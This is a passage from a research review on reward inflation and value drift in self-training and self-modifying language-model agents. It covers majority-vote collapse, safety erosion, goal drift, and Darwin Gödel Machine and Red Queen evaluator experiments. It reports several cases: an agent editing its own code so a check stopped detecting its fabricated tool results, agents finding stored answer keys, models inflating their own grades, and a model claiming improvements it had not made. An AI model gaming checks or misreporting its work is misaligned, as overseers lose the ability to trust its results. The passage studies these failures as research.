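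One possible further explanation for Llama's poor summaries is that the training algorithm reinforced the answer and the grade together. Any text that happened to come before a high grade would then have become more likely, however bad it was.

Inflation under self-grading also varied by task, from about 0.20 for film reviews to 0.92 for summaries. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed reward of 1 is more attractive on ambiguous tasks because honest work is likely to earn less. The proof is consistent with this, since the gap is at least 0.8 when honest work earns 0.2 but may be only 0.1 when it earns 0.9. They did not test this explanation separately.

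### Reward by majority vote

A model can also supply its own reward without grading its answers. In a common method, the model answers the same question many times, and every response that matches its most frequent answer earns a reward of 1. The method needs no answer key and relies on the fact that a model's most frequent answer is right more often than one of its answers picked at random.

Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 60% of its attempts and with 15 in the other 40%, and the right answer is 15. With enough attempts, 12 wins the vote. The average reward is 0.60, although accuracy is only 0.40. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens next. If p is the share of responses that match the majority, a full update changes it to

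kp/(kp + 1 − p)

Here k is a number above 1 that depends on how far the training lets the model move from its previous version. With k = 2, the shares change as follows:

| Updates | Answers 12 (also the measured reward) | Answers 15 (also the accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In real training, each update moves the model only part of the way. Even so, He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100%, as long as the same answer keeps winning and every update raises its share.

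If 15 had started with 60% instead, the same process would have led the model to give the right answer every time. The measured reward would have followed the same path from 0.60 to 1, so someone who saw only the reward couldn't distinguish the two cases.

The method can still help when most majorities are right. Suppose the correct answer gets 60% of the responses on seven out of ten questions and 40% on the other three. Average accuracy is 54%. If every majority becomes unanimous, accuracy rises to 70%, even though the model's most common answer to each question stays the same.

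### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using majority votes among its own answers. At its peak, the model's accuracy on three separate competition tests was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, training on the votes worked about as well as training on the true answers.

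The third set contained 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving slowly. The measured reward jumped suddenly as accuracy fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

In the example with 12 and 15, the model settles on its initial favourite for one question. A model could go further and win every vote by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. It proposes a reward that also checks whether the intermediate steps of the reasoning point to the final answer. A small Llama model trained with this reward solved 51.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with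 51.8% after training on true answers. But the reward still comes entirely from the model's own output.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One was to hold back 1% of the problems and stop training when the model's accuracy on them, measured against the true answers, peaked. Another was to take the majority answers from a frozen copy of the original model, so that training couldn't change the target answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably.

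Tuning the training settings seems to offer less protection. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with five different rewards that it could compute from its own output. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. A reward for high-probability responses made the model's answers too short, because every additional word lowers the probability of the whole text. Rewards for low uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. When the researchers combined the most stable settings they had found, performance still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

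They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for certainty instead of using a vote. For 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's existing tendency to be right or wrong. For the other three, it changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

### Which models benefit

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared models from the Qwen and Llama families on several subjects. Majority voting produced lasting improvement only in Qwen models with extra training in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

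A Llama model that had failed to learn from majority votes improved substantially when it was first trained on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The best results came from training it on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text before the worked solutions. The success of Shafayat and colleagues with a mathematics model may therefore be weak evidence of how majority votes would affect other models.

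### How wrong votes can push in the right direction

The calculation with 12 and 15 treats each question separately, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives this sharing as the main reason majority votes often work almost as well as true answers. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies the total to the shared weights. In the paper's batches, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it.

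Wrong votes therefore do little damage if their errors point in unrelated directions. Suppose a batch has 400 questions, and with true answers each would push the weights 1 unit in the same direction, for a total of 400 units. The vote is wrong on 100 of them, and each wrong vote adds an error of 1 unit. Unrelated errors would mostly cancel and add up to only about 10 units, the square root of 100, but errors that all point the same way would add up to 100 units, a quarter of the useful push.

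Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five Qwen and Llama models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average push from majority votes pointed the same way as the push from true answers, within the margin of error. Deliberately mismarking a random 20% of responses left the direction intact. When they instead used a length-based rule to choose which 20% to mismark, the similarity to the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At about 30% mismarked by this rule, the total push pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

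This explains improvements that the single-question account rules out. In their own training run, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 difficult test problems, none of which the model trained on. After 20 steps, it was right on 13. He and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a model separately on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The model began correctly answering two other problems that it had been getting wrong.

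The training run lasted only 20 steps, so the results do not contradict the reports of collapse. Training on votes raised the share of test problems with a correct majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%. Errors from different steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail when many questions share the same error. Giving one stock answer to everything is an extreme case of shared error, so their account fits the initial gains better than what happens after hundreds of steps.

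### Keeping other answers alive

Another way to prevent collapse is to encourage variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how much encouragement a model needs on a single question. In their simplest case, one force rewards agreement between responses, while another pulls the model towards giving all n possible answers equally often. Let c be the strength of the second force. There are then three regimes:

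- If c is below 1/n, the model settles mainly on one answer.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it ends up giving all the answers equally often.
- Between these limits, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

With ten possible answers, the limits are 0.1 and about 0.28. Suppose c is 0.2 and all answers except the leading one are equally common. The model spreads out its responses if the leading answer starts with 20% of them, but settles on that answer if it starts with 30%. The same amount of encouragement may therefore work early in training but fail once one answer has become much more common than the others. The limits are higher for majority votes than in this simplest case.

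Encouraging variety can't correct a wrong majority answer, because it treats all answers alike and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the example with 12 and 15, it could keep 15 among the responses, but 12 would still be the most common answer.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that half of them started with a wrong majority. Without a bonus for rare answers, between 66% and 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With a sufficiently large bonus, no more than 2% had. The trade-off appears in the accuracy figures:

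| Share of problems solved | Votes only | Votes with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 48% | 37% |
| At least one of 32 responses | 56% | 71% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate model | 53% | 57% |

On this deliberately difficult set, the original model, without self-training, solved 35% of the problems with a single response. It solved 60% when the separate model chose from 32 of its responses, more than either trained version.

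### Trained towards inflation

In these experiments, the score can reach its maximum without any success at the task. A self-grading model can give any text a score of 1, and a model trained by votes can give every question the same answer. This is also true in the theorem that a hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a constant utility function.

However, the researchers kept the scoring rule fixed. Training changed only the inputs to that rule, much as the agent in the grid world put fake diamonds in front of its own camera. A majority vote also still distinguishes between responses, because a lone dissenting answer earns 0, whereas a constant utility function would give it 1 like every other answer.

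A larger difference is that a hedonistic agent chooses inflation by looking ahead, whereas the language models became more likely to repeat whatever had earned a high reward. Africa and Ting used the same prompts whether or not the grade counted, so a model could not tell from the prompt which rule applied. The additional inflation under self-grading must therefore have come from the training updates. As with H59 in Eurisko, this inflation required no plan. The models also could not have refused the change, as a realistic agent would, because the training algorithm made it.

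The same evidence does little to show what a more capable model would do deliberately. Researchers could test this by telling an untrained copy that its grades will become its reward and checking whether the grades rise before any update. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understands how people use its grades might inflate them to influence whether its developers release it, even if the grades never affect its reward. Their experiment could not detect such inflation.

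### Safety can decline without any reward for it

Outside checks stop a model from inflating its reward just by giving its own work a high grade, since a faulty program still fails when it is run. But they protect only what they measure. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the solutions. The model is rewarded for correct solutions and for problems that help it learn, but not for refusing harmful requests.

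The researchers put harmful requests to the models before and after this training, and other AI models judged the replies. A 7-billion-parameter model became less safe on all three general tests:

| Test | Number of requests | Safe replies before | Safe replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 300 | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| SALAD-Bench | about 21,300 | 75.4% | 69.2% |

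The change amounts to 18 more unsafe replies on HarmBench, which could partly reflect the choice of requests, and about 1,300 more on SALAD-Bench, which is far too many for that explanation. The other Absolute Zero models also became less safe, as did a 70-billion-parameter model trained on planning tasks generated by language models. Another agent that learned to use a computer by practising on automatically generated tasks stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

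Shao and colleagues ran the Absolute Zero training on two models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. The models' safety declined gradually. The decline resembles value drift because nobody asked for less safety and the problems the models invented contained no openly harmful material.

The study does not show that a model became less safe because it trained on problems it invented. A fair test would give another copy the same amount of training on problems written by people. Earlier research, which Shao and colleagues cite, found that ordinary additional training can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. Fewer refusals also don't prove that a model's goals changed. The researchers suspect that safety training produces only shallow habits, which later training easily erodes.

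Further safety training partly reversed the decline. On HarmBench, the 7-billion-parameter model gave 251 safe replies out of 400, up from 238 before this training but still below the 256 it gave at the start.

Behaviour can also change abruptly, even when a model's weights stay the same. In another of their experiments, a customer-service agent stored records of past conversations and consulted them in later ones. Its behaviour on test requests was stable for about 50 rounds, then deteriorated sharply by round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund during those rounds, received a high rating for it, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. Each check used only ten test requests, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but researchers can identify a plausible cause from the logs. They seldom can when behaviour declines gradually through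 changes to a model's weights.

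## Experiments in which an agent edits its own written values

An agent's values are easier to study in a text file than in its weights, because researchers can read every version of the file, forbid changes, or restore an old version. In one experiment, Liang and colleagues compared coding agents that could edit such a file with agents that could not.

### Coding agents that revise their values

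Each agent used Claude Opus 5 to improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. It began every session with the code and notes it had saved, but no memory of earlier conversations. It also read a short statement of values, which it was meant to use to choose its next change when the task didn't specify one.

Four of the statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The openness statement told the agent to prefer bold rewrites and treat nothing as finished. The conservation statement told it to take the smallest well-tested step and stop once a problem was solved. The enhancement statement emphasized beating the record, and the transcendence statement emphasized serving everyone the work reaches. For comparison, some agents read only that they had no inherent values, and others read a placebo text about birdsong and the smell of rain.

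Liang and colleagues tested self-revision on one problem from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. In this problem, a program has two seconds to draw a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Its score is roughly the number of mackerel inside the polygon minus the number of sardines, added up over 150 test cases. For each statement, the researchers restored the original text at the start of every session in ten runs. In another ten, the agent could edit the text and carry its edits forward.

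| Starting values | Score with fixed statement | Score with self-revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
| Transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| Enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |

With fixed statements, every openness run beat every conservation run. The openness agents had all switched to flexible ways of searching for a shape, while the conservation agents had all kept building the polygon from columns. Self-revision reduced the gap between the highest and lowest group averages from 60,383 to 20,391. The average across all six groups hardly changed, going from about 548,300 to 546,300.

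Only the changes for openness (p = 0.009) and conservation (p = 0.045) were statistically significant. The conservation result is weak evidence by itself, because six comparisons would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if revision had no effect. The best and worst groups also tend to partly reflect luck, so they would probably be slightly closer together in new runs anyway. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the narrowing, because the openness and conservation runs had separated so completely.

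In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the revised statements tended to be several times as long as the originals, which were about 135 words, and that most had become highly specific to the task. Nobody tested whether the revised statements would help with any other task.

The wording of the statement may explain part of the drop for openness. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as a list of rules with the same priorities, which lengthened it from 133 to 175 words. The average score fell by 12,268, almost as much as under self-revision, so a lower score is poor evidence that an agent's priorities changed.

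### Convergence without inflation

A separate program calculated these scores after each run, using test cases kept outside the agent's workspace, so the narrowing is not the loss of distinctions that value inflation causes. An agent could not have raised its score by writing "everything I build is excellent" in its file. The best group's score also fell, whereas inflation would have raised any score that the agents controlled.

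The agents could also run an outside scoring program on practice cases while they worked. They could revise their reasons for choosing a change, but fixed rules forbade them to weaken the program that tested whether the change had worked.

This feedback may explain why the conservation agents improved. If cautious changes barely raised the practice score, an agent had a reason to loosen its statement. But the openness agents had the same kind of feedback and ended up with statements that served them less well, possibly because each agent saw only its own run. Liang and colleagues never told the agents that other value statements existed, so an openness agent could not know that its original text was the best of the six.

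The process resembles value drift, since the statements changed session by session and nobody chose the final versions. Similar scores don't mean that the agents came to value the same things, because two agents with different priorities can write equally good programs.

### Restoring the old text

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring the old text fixes a bad edit when the agent also has a memory.

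Tallam gave an agent a description of itself that included instructions either to be careful, ask clarifying questions and admit what it didn't know, or to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. Because Tallam supplied both descriptions, the experiment tested whether a change can be undone, not whether an agent would make one itself.

In the conditions with memory, the agent first worked under the decisive description for a user who repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers, and it could store these exchanges. It then gave advice on five uncertain situations, such as a suspicious payment and a barely tested software fix. A second model rated the advice from 1 to 7 on how decisive its style was and on how well it matched the agent's current description.

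| Condition | Current description | Memory | Decisive style | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited, with memory | Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit reversed | Careful | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the decisive-style score from 2.0 to 7.0. After Tallam restored the careful description, the score was still 3.4 above the control, so 68% of the 5.0-point shift remained. Someone who checked only the description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

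Tallam calls the result preliminary because it comes from one family of models and a small set of handmade tasks. The content of the memory is a more serious problem, because the user had asked the agent to remember that the team cared more about speed than completeness. An agent that had been careful all along might also have become more decisive after hearing this. The experiment had no such agent for comparison, so some or all of the remaining shift could come from following the user's wishes rather than from the edit.

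A follow-up tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new tasks, with a more neutral memory of 50 short technical questions and answers. Instead of using a judge, Tallam calculated the distance in meaning between each answer and the control agent's answer to the same task. A distance of 0 means the two answers had the same meaning by this measure.

| Condition | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
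|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited, with memory | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Edit reversed, memory kept | 0.149 | 0.145 |

Averaged over the individual tasks, the share of the shift that remained after reversing the edit was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku. These figures are higher than the original 0.68 but harder to interpret. The answers after the reversal were about as far from the control as the answers after the edit alone, and Tallam acknowledges that almost any change to the text a model reads might have an effect of this size.

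The design makes that explanation more likely than a lasting effect of the edit. Tallam had prepared the 50 items in advance, and the models kept nothing between calls. After the reversal, a model therefore received the careful description and the 50 items, the same input as a never-edited agent with the same memory. The items seem to have affected style in particular. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition but 575 after the reversal, perhaps because the stored answers were short.

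Ordinary variation between answers could also have contributed. Tallam set the control's distance to zero by comparing each control answer with itself, so the results don't show how much two control answers would normally differ. Tallam planned a larger study of 2,700 responses, which would include a condition with neutral filler text as long as the memory.

### Agents that drift without editing anything

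Text that builds up during a task can also pull an agent away from its goal, even when its instructions stay the same. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and the agent could not change these instructions. News stories and emails from stakeholders then put pressure on it to pursue the other goal.

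The drift score measured how much less of its budget an agent put into suitable stocks than it did without the pressure, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift). After 30 rounds, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every case.

In another test, agents had to pursue profit for a while and then return to reducing emissions. Most drifted more when the profit phase was longer. When Arike and colleagues replaced that phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift was much lower for almost every model. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy patterns from their past behaviour, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically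 significant.

They also cleared the conversation after the profit phase but left the agent's investments in place. Drift then no longer increased with the length of that phase. Tallam's first experiment lacked a comparison like this, in which only the history is removed.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with several of them and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds. But when a model took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. In the hardest version, the earlier agent had spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal and another 10 failing to return properly to the original one. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal within 10 more rounds. A coding agent that opens a values file revised in earlier sessions similarly inherits decisions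 whose reasons it may not know.

Coding agents can also drift from an instruction file that stays the same. In one test from *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, the file told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for doing the check. By the ninth of twelve tasks, the model was disobeying the file in all ten runs. This was arguably better behaviour, but an operator who relied on the file would have been wrong about what the agent was doing.

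An agent's manner can also change. *ContextEcho* (2026) describes a test of 23 models that varied only the accumulated record of a coding session. After hours of debugging, a model could give a markedly different answer from its usual cautious one, even to an unrelated question such as what its favourite programming language is.

A study of self-editing therefore needs a comparison group that faces the same tasks and pressures for the same length of time but can't edit anything. Liang and colleagues included such a group and started a new conversation each session, which limited how much context could build up. Their results are the best evidence here that access to the file itself makes a difference, though they come from one task and one model.

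### When the agent is the only judge

Liang and colleagues' agents could always check their work against an external score. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) tested six models without one. The models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model wrote its own test questions, judged the answers and decided when to stop.

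Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped by choice within ten versions in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o stopped by choice in only one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101. At version 50, the model claimed a significant improvement in empathy and ethics, but it had kept the same outline and mostly swapped words, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced".

Stroganov then checked a sample of the edits by generating answers with the prompts from before and after each edit. The same model picked the better answer from each pair, which was presented in both orders without showing which prompt had produced which answer. GPT-4o's choice depended on the order in all 20 comparisons, so its judgments didn't reliably distinguish the answers. GPT-5.1 picked the answer from the older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from the newer one in only 3.

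This comes close to value inflation, because the models kept approving edits as progress even though their answers were no better. But they expressed approval in words, so there is no rising series of values to measure. The check also compared each prompt only with the next one, so it could miss a large change built up over a hundred edits that were each too small to notice.

The values named in the prompts changed less than the prompts' wording. Honesty, clarity and curiosity kept appearing, even in the longest run. But Stroganov measured the text of the prompts, and the models' behavior may not match it.

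In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied 25 characters competing for water in a simulated desert. Each character could revise its stated values and moral boundaries, and the program kept each original profile for comparison. Of the 111 boundaries that characters added in the main runs, 27 were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In one run, the character Hale revised its profile five times and came to describe itself as capable of self-deception, but never completed a trade.

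Ng and colleagues warn that such edits aren't evidence of changed conduct. The language model may simply tend to produce this kind of moral reflection in a story about survival, and they had not yet run a comparison without assigned characters. Revisions were also uncommon. In a separate set of three shorter runs, only 8 of 75 characters changed their profiles. Many died of thirst, which left them less time to reconsider their values.

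None of these experiments tests a long run in which an agent does real work, its current values are the only standard for accepting the next edit, and researchers track its performance with a fixed measure it can't see. Stroganov's 101-version experiment comes closest, but it was a single run of a 2024 model whose only task was to rewrite its own prompt.

Researchers could adapt Liang and colleagues' method for such a test by removing the practice score, having the agent rate its own work after each session, and continuing for a hundred sessions or more. Other agents would do the same work with fixed statements. If the self-revising agents' ratings rose while their hidden scores stayed level or fell, and the other agents' ratings did not, that would be evidence that self-revision causes value inflation. Drift would be harder to establish because researchers would also have to give the agents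 choices that reveal what they are pursuing.

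## Experiments in which the evaluator can change too

Some coding agents can rewrite their whole program, not just a file of values. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which such agents improve themselves against a fixed test. The system tries each rewrite and measures the result. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead had to prove that a rewrite was an improvement, which is rarely possible for a program built around a language model.

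### Self-rewriting agents and a fixed test

The system starts with one simple agent, made of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats a loop:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier ones. High scorers and agents with few descendants have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Have that agent read the logs of its own test runs and propose a new feature for itself.
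3. Have it write the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on coding tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The agents can't change the test, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a selection of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although its search never used those tasks. This is good evidence of real improvement, because a trick that worked only on SWE-bench would not have raised the Polyglot score.

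### A perfect score without a solution

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same loop to fix a fault: when the language model's input included a long record of earlier work, it sometimes made up a tool's results without running the tool. For example, it might report that a program had passed its tests without running any. They scored each new agent from 0 to 2 for avoiding this, averaged over three tasks.

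One agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications by changing its own code so that the check no longer detected the fault, a behavior Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking. Theagent had not solved the problem. Another agent scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution, so choosing the top scorer would have meant choosing the wrong agent.

The agents in this run couldn't see the checking code. Objective hacking happened more often when agents could see it, though Zhang and colleagues give no rates. Hiding the code seems to reduce objective hacking, but it didn't prevent the perfect score.

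The scoring rule never changed, but it relied on records that the agent's own code produced, as Eurisko's did with H59. Such records need protection from the agent, and so do the right answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes commercial systems that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a score. Some agents found answer keys stored in their environment, and a pass rate of 100% overstated a true ability of 68%.

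### Letting the evaluators evolve

Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no fixed test that a program can run. But researchers can test an automatic reviewer against human reviewers' past decisions to accept or reject papers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) use such decisions to improve writers and reviewers together. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

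Each entry in this system's archive is a workspace. It contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work, and an editing agent that can modify all of this code, including its own. The search runs as follows:

1. Freeze one evaluator. Until the next checkpoint, it judges the work of every task agent that needs a judge.
2. From time to time, pick a workspace and have its editing agent produce a modified copy. Workspaces whose descendants have done well are more likely to be picked. New evaluators arise in this way, as new task agents do.
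3. Between these modifications, give the task agents one task at a time and record a pass or a fail. Test the new evaluators on cases with a known verdict, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
4. At the checkpoint, compare the frozen evaluator with its challengers on the known cases. The most accurate one takes over, and a tie leaves the old one in place.
5. If the evaluator has changed, delete every score that depended on the old one. Then return to step 1.

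Step 4 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, so that an evaluator doesn't win through a short lucky streak. The evaluator's true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding this estimate, if all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. An evaluator that was right on all 5 of its cases gets 0.61, so it loses to one that was right on 80 out of 100, which gets 0.73.

The known cases are also the system's main protection against value inflation. An evaluator that accepted every paper would act like a constant utility function, giving every writer the top score. It would win if evaluators were promoted for giving high scores. But human reviewers rejected half of the known papers, so this evaluator would be right about only half of them.

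If the system checks each candidate on all the known cases, every replacement is more accurate on them than its predecessor. If it relies on estimates with errors of up to 0.03, it could replace an evaluator whose true score is 0.80 with one whose true score is barely above 0.74. Iacob and colleagues prove that a replacement can't lower the true score by more than twice the error, or 0.06 in this example. The proof covers only accuracy on the known cases, not how well the evaluator judges new work by the agents.

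### Comparing scores across evaluators

Suppose the old evaluator accepted 16 of 20 papers by writer A. A stricter evaluator then takes over and accepts 12 of 20 papers by a newer writer, B. A's 80% looks better than B's 60%, but the two writers faced different judges. The new evaluator can settle the matter by scoring A's papers again:

| Writer | Old evaluator | New evaluator | All scores combined |
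|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| B | Not scored | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) |

B is clearly better by the new standard. Adding A's new scores to its old ones would make the two writers look equal, so the system deletes the old scores. It keeps the papers, so A doesn't have to write new ones.

A more lenient evaluator would cause the opposite mistake, making B look better than A only because the marking was more generous. If it accepted 18 of B's 20 papers, B would score 90% against A's earlier 80%, even though the same evaluator might accept 19 of A's papers.

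Iacob and colleagues ran one search without deleting old scores. In that search, changing the evaluator hardly affected the agents' ranking. As outdated scores piled up, the evaluator stopped changing and the search kept returning to the same workspaces.

Re-scoring everything after each new result would take a great deal of computation. The system therefore re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and each checkpoint comes after twice as many results as the one before. In a search with 12,288 results, this limits the re-scoring to about 25,000 records, compared with about 75 million if the system re-scored everything each time.

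Re-scoring makes the two writers' scores comparable, but the scores may still be wrong. An evaluator that favours long papers will favour them whether A or B wrote them. The choice of evaluator can also matter more than the choice of writer. When four automatic reviewers judged the same 100 papers by the best evolved writer, the strictest accepted 5% and the most lenient accepted 86%.

### What the evolving evaluators achieved

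Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed. The table shows the best agent from each:

| Task | Final measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | Share of 28 tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Share of 166 tasks passed | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Acceptance by four automatic reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
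| Writing mathematical proofs | Average grade out of 7 from three automatic graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

For the programming tasks, the final measure came from running the code, so it doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion. But the differences were only two tasks out of 28 and three out of 166.

The evolving reviewer may not have caused the improvement on DeepSWE. The search found its best coder after three changes of reviewer. Those three reviewers accepted 40 of the 41 failing programs they judged, so their verdicts gave the search almost no guidance. Changes to parts that the coder and the reviewer share are another possible cause. They made up 83% of the accepted code changes, so work on one could have helped the other.

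A more discerning reviewer later took over. On 337 programs that both it and an earlier reviewer judged, it accepted 19% of the failing programs, while the earlier reviewer accepted 85%. It also accepted fewer of the correct programs, 47% compared with 89%.

No human judged the final papers and proofs. One of the four paper reviewers came from the evolving system, but excluding that reviewer, the evolved writer still leads by about 44% to 26%. The evolved prover's lead is less secure. It appeared to beat a prover designed by people, which averaged 4.07, but excluding scores from the grader that evolved alongside it, the evolved prover averages 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The evolved prover also needed a much longer search. At a more similar cost, the evolving system's prover scored 3.73, the same as the prover from the search with fixed evaluators.

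Another experiment shows how a fixed evaluator can stop being useful. Iacob and colleagues kept the same paper reviewer for a whole run, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers. Its accuracy on the known human papers was only 78%. In a run with changing reviewers, accuracy on the known papers reached 91%, plus or minus 7 points. None of their runs let the evaluators change without the known cases, so the experiments don't measure how much protection those cases provide.

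A reviewer can do well on the known cases and still misjudge what the agents write. The best reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators judged 88% of human papers correctly, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues then collected papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both human and AI-written papers, though its accuracy on human papers was only 80%. The method assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

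### When an accepted change is a real improvement

Cai and colleagues base their rule for accepting rewrites on an inequality. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails. Let L be Z times the average improvement on those tasks, and let δ be the largest average change, up or down, that the rule allows on the tasks the agent already does well. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a new version raises its average reward on them by 0.25. This adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 to the overall average. If the reward on the other 60% changes by 0.10 on average, the worst case is a loss of 0.06, so the overall gain is at least 0.04. If it changes by 0.20, the possible loss is 0.12, so the overall average could fall by 0.02.

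The condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves. Once the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, fixing every failure can add at most 0.05, while the possible loss on the other tasks is 0.095 if δ is still 0.10. Cai and colleagues therefore offer another rule, which subtracts the measured losses instead of the largest loss allowed and so permits some changes that the original rule doesn't. But smaller gains still take more testing to confirm, and in the worst case the minimum number of test runs doubles whenever the remaining room for improvement halves.

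Cautious rules also reject good changes. In a trial on data-science programming tasks, agents generated 288 modifications and the validation rule accepted two. Repeated tests on separate tasks later showed, with 95% confidence, that one of the rejected modifications raised the average reward by at least 0.055. An archive can reduce this loss, because a system can keep an unproven version as a starting point without deploying it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

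The reward may also differ from what people want. If it is always within ε of an outcome's true value, the measured gain from an update can overstate the true gain by at most 2ε, because the new version may score ε too high and the old one ε too low. As long as the reward stays fixed, the same 2ε limit applies to the total gain over any number of updates. For example, if twenty updates bring a total measured gain of 0.20 and ε is 0.03, the true gain is at least 0.14.

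Changing evaluators weakens this guarantee. Suppose five equally accurate evaluators each oversee four of the twenty updates. Each measures a gain of 0.04, which guarantees only that the true gain is at least 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02. Over all five, the true gain is guaranteed only to be at least −0.10, so the agent could have become worse even though every evaluator measured a gain. If one evaluator scored both the first and the last version, the deduction would again be 0.06.

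### For and against a changing test

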